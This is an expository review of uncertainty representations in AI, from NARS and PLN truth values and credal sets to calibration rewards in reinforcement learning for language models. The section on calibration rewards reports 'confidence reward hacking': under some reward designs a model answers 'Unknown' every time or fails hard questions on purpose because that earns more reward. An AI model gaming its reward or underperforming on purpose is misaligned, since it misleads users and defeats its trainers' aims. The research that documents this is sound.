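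Current versions of NARS still use the pair, as in *DriftScript* (2026), a programming language for such systems. But *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) uses only the frequency to turn the program's output into answers to logic problems. A frequency of at least 0.50 means "true", at most 0.05 means "false", and anything between means "uncertain". A statement with half its evidence against it therefore counts as true, and one that holds in 40% of 10,000 cases counts as uncertain. This may suit the benchmark, but it discards the number that Wang introduced to measure lack of evidence.

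### Strength and confidence in Probabilistic Logic Networks

Ben Goertzel and colleagues wanted to keep some of the behaviour of NARS while using probability theory. *Probabilistic Logic Networks*, by Goertzel, Iklé and colleagues, cites Cox's theorem as a reason for starting from probability. In their system, PLN, each statement has a strength, which estimates the probability that it is true, and a confidence, which measures how certain that estimate is. PLN can calculate the confidence from the width of an interval around the mean of a second-order distribution.

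The pairs look alike, but a NARS frequency of 0.75 summarises past evidence, so later events cannot show it was wrong. A PLN strength of 0.75 estimates something beyond the evidence, so it can be wrong, and the confidence concerns how far off it might be. The meaning of the PLN pair is not entirely fixed, though, because the book allows several ways of calculating confidence, including "frankly non-probabilistic" rules of thumb.

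PLN also gives probabilities to terms, such as the proportion of patients who have flu. It needs them to apply Bayes' rule, for example to infer "patients with fevers have flu" from "flu patients have fevers". These probabilities depend on context: "cat" is more probable than "hydrogen atom" in a conversation about daily life and far less probable in one about the cosmos. NARS doesn't use term probabilities, so its rules can't account for how rare a disease is, which made a large difference in the coronavirus example.

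Goertzel (2024), in *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence*, compares the systems when PLN knows almost nothing about these term probabilities, so that they drop out of its formulas. He multiplies strength (or frequency) by confidence and calls the product "power". Deduction here goes from "A are B" and "B are C" to "A are C". Induction starts from two facts about the same B, and abduction from two things that share the property B. With k = 0.5, his three examples come out as follows:

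| Inference | PLN: strength × confidence | NARS: frequency × confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 0.42 × 0.72 = 0.302 | 0.477 × 0.634 = 0.302 |
| Induction | 0.42 × 0.72 = 0.302 | 0.60 × 0.502 = 0.301 |
| Abduction | 0.20 × 0.42 = 0.084 | 0.40 × 0.296 = 0.118 |

The match for deduction is exact and general. In both systems the product equals the two premise strengths times the two premise confidences, although NARS puts more of it into frequency and less into confidence. (Goertzel also reports a lower product, 0.232, for a second PLN deduction formula. That calculation divides by 1.3 where the formula limits the divisor to 1, and with the limit the result is again 0.302.)

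The match for induction is mostly luck. If x is the second premise's frequency times both confidences, the products are equal only when x + k = 1, and in this example x + k is 1.004. With Wang's default of k = 1, the NARS product would be 0.201. The same condition holds for abduction, except that x uses the first premise's frequency. In that example x + k is 0.71, so the NARS product is 41% higher.

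The two systems define their numbers differently yet arrive at similar values, but this is weak evidence that exact semantics matter little, even though that conclusion would fit MYCIN's tolerance of rounded factors. The systems agree on a product that has no clear meaning in either. A statement that holds half the time on plentiful evidence (f = 0.5, c = 0.9) has the same power as one that nearly always holds on very little (f = 0.9, c = 0.5), while Wang's expectation is 0.5 for the first and 0.7 for the second. Goertzel adds that the systems differ greatly once PLN has good term probabilities. The meaning of each number then matters, because a strength meant as a probability can be compared with how often such statements prove true. Goertzel compared the two systems only with each other, so the examples can't show which one a user should believe.

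### Sets of probabilities

A credal set is a range of acceptable probabilities, without the weights that a second-order distribution would give them. (In general, it is a closed set of probability distributions that is also convex, meaning that it includes every mixture of its members.) Suppose five neural networks, trained separately on the same records, give a patient probabilities of flu of 0.60, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.90. A second-order distribution could give each prediction a weight of one fifth, while a credal set could contain every probability from 0.60 to 0.90 without treating any as more likely than another.

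Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue for such sets in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*. The probability of drawing the ace of spades from a standard deck is 1/52, but an unknown deck may have missing or duplicate cards. A Bayesian must assign probabilities to all the possible decks, and no assignment is neutral under every description of the problem, as Cheeseman's ship showed. A set needn't favour any deck. Sets also suit cautious decisions. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) recommends evaluating actions against the whole set, and a doctor might choose the action whose worst expected result is least bad.

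Whether a system needs either representation depends on what it is predicting. According to *What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?* (2026), a second-order distribution makes sense when the truth is itself a distribution, such as the flu rate among patients with certain symptoms. For a quantity with one definite value, a single distribution can express ignorance.

*probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty in machine learning, describes second-order distributions as the most prominent approach and credal sets as an alternative. Comparisons of the two have usually also used different networks, so a better score might come from better predictions rather than from the representation. Kaizheng Wang, Yunjia Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, avoided this problem by building both representations from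 the same predictions. They used six ways of getting several predictions for each image, including training five separate networks and running one network ten times with random parts switched off. The distribution gave each prediction equal weight, while the credal set covered the range from the lowest to the highest predicted probability for each class.

To reduce either representation to one number, the researchers tried three measures for each. They then tested whether accuracy rose when the system declined to answer its most uncertain cases, and whether uncertainty was higher on unfamiliar images. The test images included tissue slides, ships and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. These are the averages for networks trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar images:

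| Representation | Measure | Accuracy when declining (area under curve) | Detecting unfamiliar images (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | Mutual information | 0.981 | 0.766 |
| Distribution | Label-wise variance | 0.982 | 0.769 |
| Distribution | Wasserstein distance | 0.982 | 0.817 |
| Credal set | Entropy difference | 0.976 | 0.780 |
| Credal set | Maximum mean imprecision | 0.982 | 0.804 |
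| Credal set | Generalised Hartley | 0.982 | 0.830 |

Neither representation was better overall. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the predictions lie from a central one, did best in the statistical comparisons on declining to answer, though the gaps were tiny. The generalised Hartley measure, which measures how many classes the credal set leaves possible, had the highest average in all four main tests with unfamiliar images. Changing the measure within either representation moved the AUROC by about 0.05, but the best distribution and the best credal set were only 0.013 apart. The Hartley measure also takes a lot of computation because it requires a calculation for every subset of the classes. Ten classes have 1,024 subsets, and a thousand classes have far too many to compute.

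The study covers only credal sets built from the lowest and highest of a few networks' predictions. Adding another network can widen such a set but never narrow it, so its width partly reflects the number of networks. A NARS confidence of 0.80 corresponds to four units of evidence, but neither the spread of five networks' predictions nor their range corresponds to a definite amount of evidence.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

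Researchers usually say these measures are meant to estimate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which more data could reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, so more data can't remove it. In the usual calculation, total uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction. For a yes-or-no question, entropy is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and 0 at certainty. The average entropy of the individual predictions is the aleatoric part, and the remainder, called the mutual information, is the epistemic part. If two networks both give 0.5, the whole bit is aleatoric, but if one gives 0 and the other gives 1, the whole bit is epistemic.

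Other definitions give a different answer in the second case. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a 2025 blog post by Kirchhof and colleagues for the machine-learning conference ICLR, considers a learner that has narrowed the possibilities down to two models, one certain of "yes" and the other certain of "no". Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it means disagreement between the models, but close to its minimum if it means the number of models still possible, since only two remain. Under a third definition, it is the distance from the training data, which the example doesn't specify.

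The two parts are also hard to separate in practice. The ICLR post cites tests by Mucsányi and colleagues in which the aleatoric and epistemic estimates had rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 for all twelve methods. The supposedly aleatoric estimates were about as good as the epistemic ones at detecting unfamiliar inputs, the standard task for epistemic estimates. *Position* (2026), a paper on predictive uncertainty, finds that researchers agree more about what "aleatoric" means than about "epistemic", which they often treat as whatever uncertainty is left over.

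Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, as uncertainty that more data would reduce, contradicts the usual measure of it, mutual information. Suppose all the training data come from one place, where each label is the result of a fair coin toss. The system must predict a label in a second place, where every label equals the same hidden bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The system has one bit of uncertainty about that label, and all of it is epistemic according to the mutual-information measure. But it isn't epistemic according to the definition, because no amount of data from the first place would reduce it, although a single label from the second place would remove it. Young concludes that uncertainty is reducible only relative to a source of data, and distinguishes uncertainty that more of the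 same data would remove from uncertainty that only data from a different source would remove.

He also shows that disagreement among separately trained networks can be a poor guide to the epistemic term. In one mathematical setting, the disagreement shrinks to zero while the true value stays positive. In another, where the networks fit their training data exactly, it reflects their random starting weights, on a scale that the programmer sets. Disagreement that looks like a lack of evidence may therefore come from the training procedure.

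### Starting from the decision

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) attribute the confusion to having too few concepts. They find that "aleatoric" is used for the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the test data, the average entropy of a model's individual predictions, and the entropy that would remain in its prediction after unlimited data. "Epistemic" is used for uncertainty about a model's internal parameters, the mutual information, and the amount by which unlimited data would reduce the entropy of its prediction. These quantities can all differ. For example, two settings of a network's weights may give identical predictions, so uncertainty about the weights need not make any prediction uncertain.

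Their replacement begins with a decision and a loss, which measures how bad each action is given the truth. The system chooses the action with the lowest expected loss under its beliefs, and its uncertainty is the expected loss of that action. If the action is to predict a number and the loss is the squared error, the uncertainty is the variance. If the action is to state a probability distribution and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the truth, the uncertainty is the entropy.

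Suppose treating a healthy patient has a loss of 1 and failing to treat a flu patient has a loss of 3. At a 75% probability of flu, the doctor should treat, with an expected loss of 0.25. At 25%, treating and not treating both have an expected loss of 0.75. Entropy and variance are the same at both probabilities, but this doctor's uncertainty, measured by the lowest expected loss, is three times as large at 25%.

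Reducible uncertainty is then the expected fall in this loss from a stated amount of data, collected in a stated way. If the 25% comes from thousands of similar patients, data from another thousand would barely reduce the loss. A test that is right 80% of the time, for sick and healthy patients alike, would lower the expected loss from 0.75 to 0.30. The test is worth ordering if it costs less than 0.45, in the same units as the loss. The doctor can decide this without classifying the uncertainty as aleatoric or epistemic. Bickford Smith and colleagues also define a version for unlimited data, but advise against relying on it because nobody has unlimited data.

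A mislabelled quantity can still be useful. In simulations simple enough for exact calculation, mutual information was often a poor estimate of how far a prediction's entropy would eventually fall. It was a better estimate of how much the next observation would reveal about the model's parameters. In experiments where a system chose its own training examples, choosing by mutual information worked better than choosing by the prediction's entropy, even though entropy tended to be the better estimate of its own eventual fall.

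Bickford Smith and colleagues give "uncertainty" a single definition, but two doctors with the same beliefs and different loss functions will get different values. Their approach also requires a loss function, which can be hard to specify, and usually relies on the model to simulate the data it might collect. They stress that the result is the expected loss under the system's own beliefs. If those beliefs are wrong, the actual loss can be much larger than expected, so they want people to check the system's predictions against outside data before trusting it.

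## The case for letting systems learn their own representation

A designer who represents uncertainty with probabilities, certainty factors or counts of evidence also has to choose the propositions they apply to. Before Pathfinder's pathologist could assess any probabilities, somebody had to decide which lymph-node diseases and which features of a slide the program would cover. Researchers who prefer learned representations object mainly to this step, because they think much of what a competent system knows doesn't take the form of a list of propositions.

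An experienced doctor may notice that a patient looks ill in a way that no box on a medical form covers. A network trained on whole clinical notes could learn this pattern without anyone naming it first. On this view, the network should also represent its uncertainty in whatever way helps with the task.

### Ngo's objections to Bayesianism

The AI researcher Richard Ngo makes the philosophical case. As he describes it, Bayesianism gives each proposition a credence, a degree of belief that obeys the laws of probability and changes by Bayes' rule. Ngo challenges the underlying assumption that propositions are simply true or false, while many other critics challenge the credences or the rule for changing them.

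Ngo's first objection is that truth comes in degrees. "There is a shop 500 metres from my house" may be roughly true without being exactly true. In an example Ngo takes from the writer David Chapman, someone says there is water in the refrigerator, meaning the water in the cells of an aubergine. The statement is true in one sense but useless in the usual one. Words like "large" and "happy" have no sharp boundaries.

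The other objection is that people reason with models, not with separate propositions. Someone's sense of how liquids flow, or of what a friend is like, is much richer than anything they could write down as sentences. Ngo thinks the same is true of the knowledge in a neural network's weights. Most scientific work also goes into constructing models, while Bayes' rule only helps to choose between hypotheses somebody already has. Ngo concludes that Bayesianism describes a special case, in which all the relevant hypotheses are under consideration and exactly one of them is true.

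John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, replied that degrees of truth are the wrong tool for these examples. The useful question about the shop is how many metres off the 500-metre figure might be. "Large" has several interpretations, and the interesting problem is how listeners use context to pick one. A Bayesian program can treat the intended meaning as another unknown variable. Some uncertainty about it may remain even when the program knows every physical fact, which Wentworth compares to uncertainty about the temperature of a gas. In the standard model, temperature determines the spread of the particles' velocities, and someone who knew every velocity would still be very slightly unsure of the temperature.

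Ngo answered that vagueness doesn't follow the laws of probability. Someone might give "the Earth is a sphere" a credence of 0.8 to express that it is mostly true. If they are also certain that all points on a sphere's surface are equally far from its centre, they must give a credence of at least 0.8 to the claim that the same is true of the Earth. That claim is plainly false, since the Earth has mountains.

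Making the word more precise removes the puzzle, as other readers of Ngo's argument suggested. If "sphere" means that every point on the surface is within 0.5% of the average distance from the centre, the Earth is a sphere, and the conclusion is also true within the same 0.5% tolerance. But somebody has to choose that tolerance, which is easy for one sentence about the Earth and much harder for a system that has to handle nearly every word people use.

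A different reply to the claim about models was that they consist of propositions anyway. A computer program is a string of bits, and "bit 37 is a 1" is a proposition, though it means almost nothing alone. Ngo accepts that propositions can describe a model, but thinks claims about reality mostly have the form "this model fits well here", which is rarely entirely true or false. He admits some tension here, because a good model usually lets people say that a quantity in the world is close to one of the model's variables. Wentworth agrees that reasoning should use large models, and points out that Bayesians already define each probability within a model and compare models by how well they predict the data.

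That comparison is hard to interpret when we know that all the models are false. The Earth is neither exactly a sphere nor exactly an ellipsoid, so it is unclear what a probability of 0.7 for the ellipsoid would mean. It could be the probability that the ellipsoid is closer to the truth than the sphere, or the probability that the ellipsoid is true assuming one of the two is. Neither reading explains why anyone should choose actions by averaging over the two models, since the better one might still be badly wrong.

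The replies therefore answer the objection about truth better than the one about models. Ngo has since said that he should have put the objection about models first, and that most formal accounts of fuzzy truth look useless. But that objection counts more against a fixed list of hypotheses than against numbers with a stated meaning. A belief network is also a model, and its designer can replace it with a better one, but neither Bayes' rule nor the designer's tables give the program a way to find the better one itself.

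### What one or two numbers leave out

The fixed list becomes a practical problem in conversation. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci argue in *Position* (2025), a paper on language-model agents, that neither a single uncertainty score nor separate aleatoric and epistemic scores can express what a chatbot is unsure of.

Suppose a parent types "Temperature of 38.5, should we see a doctor?" The answer depends heavily on whether the patient is a newborn or an adult. If the chatbot thinks there is a 40% chance that the patient is a newborn, and would recommend a doctor with probability 0.95 for a newborn and 0.1 for an adult, its overall probability of recommending one is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.44. It could also arrive at 0.44 for a patient whose age it knows if medical opinion is divided. Although the probability is the same, the chatbot should ask the patient's age in the first case and explain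 the disagreement in the second.

Splitting the number into aleatoric and epistemic parts doesn't help much. The parent's message doesn't give the patient's age, so the uncertainty is irreducible given that input, and hence aleatoric. But the chatbot can ask, which makes the uncertainty reducible and hence epistemic. If the parent doesn't know the answer to a follow-up question, it becomes aleatoric again. Kirchhof and colleagues follow the engineers Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen, who concluded that the labels only show which uncertainties the model's builder intends to reduce.

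They propose three lines of research instead. One concerns underspecification, where the user leaves out part of the task or context. "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?" has different answers in different countries, and an earlier study found such ambiguities in 56% of the test questions in a collection of Google queries. In another study, GPT-3.5 Turbo could tell ambiguous questions from clear ones only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models may well do better, since that one is several generations old. But more training data can't remove the ambiguity, because only the user has the missing information.

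Another line of work, interactive learning, is about which follow-up questions to ask and when to stop. Users will give up on an agent that asks too many, but an agent that asks none must either guess silently or give a long answer that covers every case. The third line is about the final answer, which could describe the remaining possibilities, explain why the agent can't decide between them and state what would settle the matter. This answer should cover the likely possibilities without padding and match the possibilities the model represents internally. Otherwise, the model could repeat caveats from similar training examples.

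This is a strong argument against reporting a single score. It is a weaker argument against probabilities inside the system. To describe uncertainty about the task, *Position* itself uses a probability formula:

P(y | x) = ∫ P(y | t) P(t | x) dt

Here x is the conversation so far, t is a task the user might have in mind, and y is the next piece of the answer. A program that stored every term of this formula could work out what to ask. The same paper suggests choosing questions by an estimated reduction in mutual information, which is also a probabilistic quantity. But nobody can list all the tasks and all the missing facts in advance. A language model has at least learned something about them from text, so its designers don't need the list.

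### Weighing evidence without a unit for uncertainty

A system with no stored probabilities can still combine evidence exactly as Bayes' rule requires. The clearest example comes from neuroscience, where Wei Ji Ma, Jeffrey Beck, Peter Latham and Alexandre Pouget proposed in 2006 that groups of neurons represent uncertainty through a probabilistic population code. *The Redemption of Noise* (Echeveste and Lengyel, 2018) explains this code for non-specialists.

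An animal locating a bird by sight and sound may use one population of neurons for each cue. Each neuron's tuning curve describes its average response, which is highest at the neuron's preferred position and falls off with distance from it. A gain multiplies the responses of a whole population, and for the visual population it is high in clear light and low in fog. The bird's position therefore affects where the activity is centred, and the cue's reliability affects how much activity there is.

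The responses are noisy, so the same bird in the same place produces a different pattern of electrical pulses, or spikes, each time. Let neuron i have preferred position sᵢ and fire rᵢ spikes. If the tuning curves are bell-shaped with width σ, cover all positions evenly, and the spikes follow independent Poisson distributions (the standard model for counts of random events), then

log P(r | s) = −Σ rᵢ(s − sᵢ)² / 2σ² + terms that don't depend on s

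This likelihood is a bell curve as a function of the bird's position s. Its centre is the average of the neurons' preferred positions, weighted by their spike counts, and its variance is σ² divided by the total number of spikes.

Now suppose the visual cue is at 10 with a gain of 4, and the sound is at 16 with a gain of 2. For simplicity, let the gain equal the total number of spikes. A third population adds the activity of the other two, neuron by neuron, so it has six spikes in total, and their centre is

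(4 × 10 + 2 × 16) / 6 = 12

The Bayesian calculation gives the same answer. If the two cues are independent and no position is more probable beforehand, the correct combined likelihood is the product of the separate ones. Multiplying likelihoods means adding their logarithms, and the formula above shows that adding spikes does this. Equivalently, Bayes' rule weights each cue by 1 divided by its variance. Those weights are 4/σ² and 2/σ², so the estimate is 12, with a variance of σ²/6.

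A plain average of the two positions would have been 13. If fog cuts the visual gain to 1, the same addition with the same connections gives (10 + 32) / 3 = 14, which is closer to the sound. No neuron in the network stands for "reliability" or "variance", and the third population needs no information about the fog beyond the spikes.

The method works only if reliability scales the mean and variance of the response by the same factor, as it does for Poisson spikes, and if the pattern of activity keeps roughly the same shape as the stimulus moves. Some correlation between neurons is allowed, but other kinds of noise make the method fail. For example, if the noise had a fixed variance whatever the gain, a cue's reliability would grow with the square of its gain, so the weights should be 16 and 4. With tuning curves much broader than the gap between the cues, the correct estimate would be about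 (16 × 10 + 4 × 16) / 20 = 11.2, but simple addition would still give about 12. To correct this, the network would have to measure each gain and adjust its weights every time.

Real neurons only partly meet these conditions. Echeveste and Lengyel report that the ratio of variance to mean can change when a stimulus appears or its contrast changes. Experiments have confirmed a central prediction, that a weighted sum of neural responses is enough to recover the likelihood, but they varied at most one distracting factor, such as contrast. Theoretical work suggests that a weighted sum could easily stop being enough when a realistic mixture of factors varies.

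A trained network may not need such convenient noise. According to *Efficient probabilistic inference in generic neural networks trained with non-probabilistic feedback*, a cue's reliability does more than scale neurons' responses in some real cases. For instance, the contrast of a moving image also changes which speed a neuron prefers. The population code can't handle this, but generic networks combined such cues successfully after training on feedback that contained no probabilities. This result doesn't settle whether such networks encode whole posteriors.

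The bird example shows that a system can use uncertainty correctly without storing it as a separate item. The uncertainty still has an exact meaning, because anyone who knows the tuning curves can count the spikes and calculate the variance. Theorists know how to read this code because they chose it, but for most trained networks nobody has the equivalent of the tuning curves.

### Drexler's structured representations

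In *Language for Intelligent Machines* (2021), K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, suggested letting training determine the meanings while keeping a structure that people can follow. He called the result quasilinguistic neural representations (QNRs). QNRs consist of embeddings (learned lists of numbers that stand for things or ideas) linked together in a graph.

QNRs are modelled on human language, with embeddings in place of words and graphs in place of grammar. An embedding can represent anything a word can, since one could assign each word an embedding, and it can also describe a particular face or scan that no phrase captures. Directed graphs can represent any sentence's grammatical structure and many structures that no sentence has. Drexler concludes that QNRs can be strictly more expressive than natural language. The full report, *QNRs* (2021), adds that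 words are poorly suited to neural training because vocabularies are not differentiable. Training works by many tiny adjustments, which can move an embedding for "flu" slightly towards "cold" but can't change a word gradually.

In a medical system, one node might hold an embedding of a patient's rash, linked to another for the drug she took the day before. The system would store this in a large external collection, find related cases by searching for similar embeddings, and merge descriptions that partly match. Symbolic programs merge descriptions by exact matching. Drexler wants an approximate version that can make a vague entry more specific as the system receives compatible information. The system could then represent partial knowledge without assigning it a probability.

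People could read at least part of such a collection. Because each node and link tends to carry its own meaning, a translator could turn many entries into ordinary sentences, and an editor could correct one entry without retraining everything. Drexler expects that even in bad cases people could tell what an entry is about, such as stars rather than molecules, though they might not understand its content.

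One objection is that if designers force a network to store its knowledge in tidy graphs and it still performs as well as before, the opaque computation it relied on has probably moved to the parts they left unconstrained. Drexler replies that a system's design affects where knowledge goes. Opaque networks would still handle skills such as driving or conversation, and facts would go into the shared store. This seems plausible for facts like the date of a drug trial, but it's less clear for the judgment that two slightly different rashes count as the same symptom, which would depend on the embeddings. Embeddings can also drift as training continues, so the meaning of old entries might gradually change.

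"More expressive" also describes only what a QNR could represent, and training might not make it represent all of that. The prospectus promises better "epistemic quality" but doesn't specify how an entry would record its degree of support. A designer could attach a count of evidence to each node, as NARS does to its statements, but that would again mean choosing a quantity by hand.

### What the designer gives up

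It is hard to check how a system encodes uncertainty in any representation it has learned. Neuroscientists have the same trouble with brains. One hypothesis is that neurons use a population code in which stronger activity means greater reliability. *Representation of visual uncertainty through neural gain variability* develops a different hypothesis, that uncertainty shows up in how much the responses vary, and describes the question as still under debate. An animal could combine its senses well under either hypothesis.

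Defenders can answer that people should test the behaviour instead. In the bird example, they can turn down the visual gain and see whether the estimate moves from 12 to 14. If it moves correctly across many combinations of cues, the system uses uncertainty correctly, whatever its internal code. This is a good test when someone can calculate the correct posterior, as in a laboratory task with two cues, but nobody can do that for most questions people ask a chatbot. A test also gives little evidence about conditions it didn't include.

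Combining two systems is harder still, as the neural-network researcher LeCun (2006) admits in a tutorial on energy-based models, an approach he favours. An energy-based model gives each possible answer a number, called its energy, and chooses the answer with the lowest energy. Only the order matters for that choice, so the units are arbitrary. Suppose one model gives flu an energy of 1 and a cold 3, while another gives flu 6 and a cold 5. The energies add up to 7 for flu and 8 for a cold, so the combined system chooses flu. Multiplying the second model's energies by 10 changes none of its own decisions, but the totals become 61 for flu and 53 for a cold, so the combined system now chooses a cold.

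LeCun's remedy is to turn energies into probabilities, most simply with the Gibbs distribution:

P(y | x) = exp(−βE(y, x)) / Σ exp(−βE(y′, x))

The sum runs over all possible answers y′, and β sets the scale. The formula produces positive numbers that add up to 1, but it doesn't determine β. With β = 1, the second model's probability of flu is 0.27 on the original scale and about 0.00005 after the multiplication. Someone still has to fit β to actual outcomes, or train the model so that the differences between energies give accurate probabilities.

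*Loss Functions for Discriminative Training of Energy-Based Models* (2005) says that one advantage of probability is that components can be trained separately and then assembled. The usual alternative is to train all the components together, so that they develop a common scale. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) still presents energy-based models as part of the basic building block of LeCun's proposed design for machines that reason and plan. But joint training isn't possible when a hospital buys its flu model and its X-ray model from different companies. Kirchhof and colleagues likewise concede that well-calibrated numbers are preferable when one automated system passes its uncertainty to another, since a program can compare a number with a threshold more easily than it can interpret a paragraph. Even the two neural populations could add their spikes only because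 they used compatible codes for position.

The remaining drawback is that mistakes are harder to find and correct. A maintainer can correct a stored probability that doesn't match the patients' results, but no single activation in a network can be wrong in this way. Ngo would judge the model as a whole, as machine learning researchers do when they measure a network's average error on a set of examples. He notes that the result depends heavily on which examples one chooses. The average error also doesn't show where the fault is. Two networks can make the same number of errors for different reasons, and one of them may be relying on a pattern that won't hold next winter.

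Designers of probabilistic systems have less of an advantage here than it might seem. Wentworth's own example is a Bayesian program built on the assumption that its world is a simple grid game, then connected to a webcam. Its variables would correspond to nothing in front of the camera.

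## The case for learned models that report a meaningful number

A hospital can use a flu model without understanding its weights if about nine in ten of the patients who get a 0.9 from it have flu. Researchers who take the third position let training shape the inside of the system and require an interpretable quantity only where a doctor or another program relies on one. Their designs get that quantity from different places, which affects what it means.

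### Calibration rewards

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a question many times and an algorithm makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as a well-supported answer, and a wrong answer gets 0 however confidently the model states it. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained the model Qwen3-8B this way on mathematics. Its average confidence on a set of competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and it became more overconfident.

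Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q after each answer and add a Brier term to the reward:

R = a − (q − a)²

Here a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The term (q − p)² is smallest when q = p, so the model earns the most on average by stating the true probability. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating a confidence of 0.7 earns 0.49 on average, and stating 0.9 earns 0.45. The remaining term, p², grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 40% chance of being right could earn at most 0.16 on average.

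This second property disappears if the reward consists of the Brier term alone. The best expected reward is then −p(1 − p), which is −0.21 for the 70% answer and 0 for an answer that is certain to be wrong. A model can get a perfect score by answering "Unknown" every time with a confidence of 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking, and they produced it in a small model, Qwen 2.5 (3B). These are its accuracies on questions about a set of supplied documents, some of which the researchers had removed:

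| Reward during training | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier term only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Right answer plus Brier term | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right answer plus doubled Brier term | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Right answer plus logarithmic term | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Doubling the Brier term changes the best expected reward to p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half. With the logarithmic term, it is negative when p is below about 0.65. On questions where p is below these thresholds, failing deliberately earns a higher expected reward than an honest attempt, and the largest relative losses were indeed on the hard questions. All three confidence terms are proper scoring rules, so using a proper rule is not enough when the model also chooses the answer it will be scored on.

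*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that Damani and colleagues' reward also has a practical interpretation. Suppose a user acts on an answer only if the stated confidence is above some threshold t. Acting on a right answer gains 1 − t, acting on a wrong one loses t, and doing nothing scores 0. With these stakes, acting breaks even on average if the answer has probability t of being right. If users' thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a stated confidence of q leads everyone with a threshold below q to act. The average result across all users is q − q²/2 for a right answer and −q²/2 for a wrong one. Doubling these gives 1 − (1 − q)² and −q², the reward above. A confidence of 0.75 is therefore the break-even point for someone who loses three times as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one.

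### How well the rewards work

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions, each with eight paragraphs of text that often lacked one or both of the relevant paragraphs. Compared with ordinary training, the new reward cut the expected calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% with the new reward and 63.0% with ordinary training. Most of the improvement came from the reward, since asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence only lowered its calibration error to 0.34.

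On six kinds of question it had not trained on, however, the model's calibration error was 0.21. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, retested the method with training on mathematics and got similar errors on new tasks:

| Model and training questions | Accuracy on familiar tasks: ordinary reward | Accuracy on familiar tasks: calibration reward | ECE on new tasks: ordinary reward | ECE on new tasks: calibration reward |
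|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, documents (Damani and colleagues) | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics (Lee and Lee) | 56.9% | 54.8% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics (Lee and Lee) | 66.6% | 66.0% | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Llama-8B, mathematics (Lee and Lee) | 59.5% | 52.1% | 0.53 | 0.28 |

The reward roughly halves the error on new tasks, but a confidence that is off by 20 percentage points is still hard to use. The reward also lowers accuracy, by under one point in some cases and more than seven in others.

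That loss of accuracy is consistent with the proof that the reward favours both accuracy and honesty, because the proof concerns a model that has already reached the highest possible expected reward, and real training has to get there in steps. Ma and colleagues show that if a model is overconfident, and its confidence tends to be higher when it is right, then a step that improves accuracy conflicts with one that improves calibration. They therefore reward the answer and the stated confidence separately, applying each reward to its own part of the text. On five mathematics benchmarks, this matched the accuracy of ordinary training and reduced calibration error from 0.435 before training to 0.128. Lee and Lee add a second confidence, for the reasoning rather than the answer, and recover most of the lost accuracy on Llama-8B.

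Ma and colleagues' method changes what the number means, though. Part of its training target is the share of the model's attempts at a question that are correct. If five of eight are correct, that share is 0.625, which is much less noisy than a 0 or a 1. But it is the chance that the model gets the question right. A user reading one answer needs the chance that this answer is right, which may be different.

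A separate classifier is a serious alternative to these methods. Damani and colleagues trained one to predict whether the ordinary model's answers were right, and its calibration error was 0.07 on familiar questions and 0.24 on new ones. On mathematics, it was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones than the model trained with the calibration reward. It requires running two large models instead of one, but it does not change the first model's accuracy.

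### Forecasts of real events

Questions about future events make a good test because no model can have memorised the answers. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions from the news, using a different proper scoring rule as the reward each time. They then tested it on 965 others:

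| Reward | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.110 | 0.186 | 0.725 |
| Logarithmic | 0.043 | 0.165 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.057 | 0.165 | 0.751 |
| Beta(8,8), which concentrates on probabilities near 0.5 | 0.095 | 0.173 | 0.737 |

For comparison, 28.5% of the test events happened, so a forecaster who said 28.5% every time would have a Brier score of 0.204. All these rewards are highest on average for an honest forecast, but they penalize errors differently, and after 200 training steps that difference still affects the models. The main comparison used one training run per reward, so the small gap between the logarithmic and Brier versions may be chance, but the weaker calibration with Beta(8,8) is less likely to be.

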